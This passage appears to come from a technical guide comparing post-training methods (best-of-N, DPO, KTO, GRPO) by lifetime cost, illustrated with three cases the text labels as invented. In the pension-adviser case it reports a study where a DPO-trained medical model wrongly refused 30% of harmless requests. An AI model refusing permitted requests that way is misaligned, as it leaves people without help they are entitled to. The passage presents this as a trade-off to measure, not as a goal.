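Best-of-N is a good baseline for reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises giving both methods the same computation and attributes it to a bug if PPO does worse. A weak grader or an unsuitable task could also be the reason. The comparison leaves out the cost of serving best-of-N's extra responses. The guide roughly estimates that win rate rises by 10 to 15 points with N = 16 and 15 to 20 with N = 64, so generating four times as many responses adds only about 5 points.

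The team should then rerun its older tests and read some complete conversations. In SmolLM3's training, a bug replaced the personas in the data with a default system prompt, and the model sometimes switched character in the middle of a conversation. The developers found the bug only by talking to the model, and fixing it didn't change the test scores.

If the new version has lost an ability, a check that takes minutes helps the team choose a repair. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an ability that returns with a careful prompt or a few examples is probably still in the weights, and changing the prompt or β may restore it. If the original model succeeds and neither prompting nor examples restore the ability in the new one, the training has probably overwritten it. The team should then return to an earlier checkpoint and mix some older data into the next run. This is only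 a rule of thumb.

Before release, someone should restore the previous version once as a rehearsal and record how long it takes.

### Cost over the product's life

The method with the best test score can still be the wrong choice if it costs too much to run or update. Over a year, the cost is:

cost = setup + updates × cost per update + queries × (serving cost + failure rate × cost of a failure)

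The last term is the hardest to estimate and often the largest. A rough estimate is better than leaving it out, which amounts to assuming that failures have no consequences.

The same reasoning shows when to stop experimenting. Another experiment is worth running if:

chance that it changes the choice × gain if it does > cost of the experiment

Suppose testing more variants of DPO would cost $4,000, and the team estimates a 15% chance of finding one that saves $10,000. The expected saving is $1,500, less than the cost of testing, so the team should stop. An experiment with too few prompts to detect the difference that matters isn't worth running either, since its result shouldn't change the team's choice.

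The three cases below are invented, and so are all their costs and success rates.

### A small shop with thumbs ratings and one GPU

A garden-equipment shop answers 200 customer questions a day with an 8-billion-parameter open model on one 80 GB GPU. The shop has collected 4,500 thumbs-up and 1,500 thumbs-down clicks, and customers complain that the replies ramble. The questions in the *Hitchhiker's Guide* would lead the shop directly to KTO.

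The GPU is too small for full training but has room for a LoRA adapter. The shop has no preference pairs and no grader it trusts, so it can choose between a better prompt, SFT and KTO. It spends two days improving the prompt. Staff prefer the new replies on 64% of 200 test prompts, and the share of bad replies falls from 12% to 8%.

KTO might reduce that share to 6%. A bad reply costs the shop $1 on average, because one in four leads to a phone call that costs $4 in staff time. The improvement would save 73,000 × 0.02 × $1, or $1,460 a year. Cleaning the ratings and training the adapter would take six days at $500 a day, so the shop would need just over two years to recover the $3,000.

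Even that assumes KTO works, and checking would cost more than the training. If KTO fixed 5% of replies and spoiled 3%, confirming the gain would take about 1,540 prompts. At a minute per reply, reading both replies to each prompt would take 51 hours and cost about $3,200. The shop should keep the new prompt and not train the model.

At ten times the traffic, the shop would save $14,600 a year and recover the full $6,200 in about five months, which would reverse the choice. Before training, it should find out what customers were rating. If 600 of the thumbs-down clicks were about late deliveries, it should drop them, which would leave five good ratings for every bad one. By Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule, each remaining bad rating should count 3.3 to 5 times as much as a good one.

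### A regulated adviser with few expert labels

A pension advice firm's model answers 100,000 questions a year. A serious error costs the firm an average of $2,000 in complaints and compensation, and an unnecessary referral to a human adviser costs $25. The firm has 400 preference pairs, each consisting of a draft and an expert's correction.

The model makes about 500 serious errors a year. Experts read a sample and attribute 70% to missing knowledge, because the model relies on outdated rules. Retrieving the current rules into the prompt cuts the total to 150. Most of the remaining errors occur because the model tends to answer before the customer has given enough information, so preference training could plausibly help.

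But 400 pairs is not many for DPO, since OpenAI suggests thousands to tens of thousands, depending on the use. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on the rejected ones, so the experts' time is best spent correcting drafts thoroughly. Even then, DPO could make the model too cautious.

*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* shows how large that trade-off can be.

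In the final training cycle of one medical model in that 2025 study, KTO reached a safety score of 0.75 and wrongly refused 9% of harmless requests, while DPO reached 0.81 and wrongly refused 30%. In a weighted average of safety and avoiding wrongful refusals, KTO scores higher unless safety gets more than 78% of the weight. The adviser can set the weights according to what unsafe answers and wrongful refusals cost it.

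| Option | Serious errors | Needless referrals | Training and review | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with current rules | 150 | 4,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Prompt and DPO | 90 | 9,000 | $40,000 | $445,000 |
| Prompt and human review | 30 | 4,000 | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| Prompt, DPO and human review | 18 | 9,000 | $160,000 | $421,000 |

In the options with review, a person checks the riskiest 15% of answers before they go out, at $8 per answer, and catches 80% of the serious errors. Review is the cheapest option by a wide margin. DPO also prevents errors, but the extra referrals it causes cost more than it saves.

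The firm can't measure error rates this low on ordinary traffic. Distinguishing 150 errors per 100,000 answers from 90 would take about 52,000 answers from each version. But suppose nearly all serious errors come from a recognizable 1% of questions. On those questions the error rates are 15% and 9%, and about 460 answers from each version are enough. At five minutes per answer and $150 an hour, the experts' time would cost about $11,500.

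With review in place, DPO prevents 12 more errors a year but adds $165,000 in referral and training costs, so a serious error would have to cost more than $13,750 to change the decision. If customers needed immediate answers, review would be impossible, and DPO would pay for itself once an error cost more than $2,750.

### A coding assistant with tests and frequent updates

A software company's coding assistant handles a million requests a year, and each request comes with tests that the assistant's code must pass. Each attempt costs 2 cents, and each unsolved request takes up about a dollar's worth of a developer's time. The company's code library changes every month, and the team moves to a better base model every quarter.

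GRPO is feasible because the tests make a good grader and the model solves 35% of requests on the first attempt, far above the 5% warning level for reinforcement learning. But the assistant can also use the same tests at run time, making up to four attempts and stopping as soon as one passes.

The monthly changes can go in the prompt as documentation, but each new base model needs its own GRPO run, which costs $40,000 including tests.

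| Option | Average attempts | Solved | Serving | Unsolved requests | Training | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 35% | $20,000 | $650,000 | $0 | $670,000 |
| Up to four attempts | 2.72 | 52% | $54,400 | $480,000 | $0 | $534,400 |
| GRPO, one attempt | 1 | 50% | $20,000 | $500,000 | $160,000 | $680,000 |
| GRPO, up to four attempts | 2.35 | 61% | $47,000 | $390,000 | $160,000 | $597,000 |

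GRPO with up to four attempts solves the most requests, but four training runs a year cost more than the extra solutions are worth. The team should use repeated attempts without training. It should also have developers review a sample of the accepted code, since code can pass the tests and still be hard to maintain.

The choice depends on how often the team has to retrain. Before training costs, GRPO saves $97,400 a year when both versions get up to four attempts, enough for two training runs but not three. A team that changed its base model only twice a year should therefore train, and so should one with twice the traffic, because its saving would cover all four runs. If live requests came without tests, the assistant would have no way to choose among attempts, so both versions would get only one. GRPO would then save $150,000 a year, enough for three runs.
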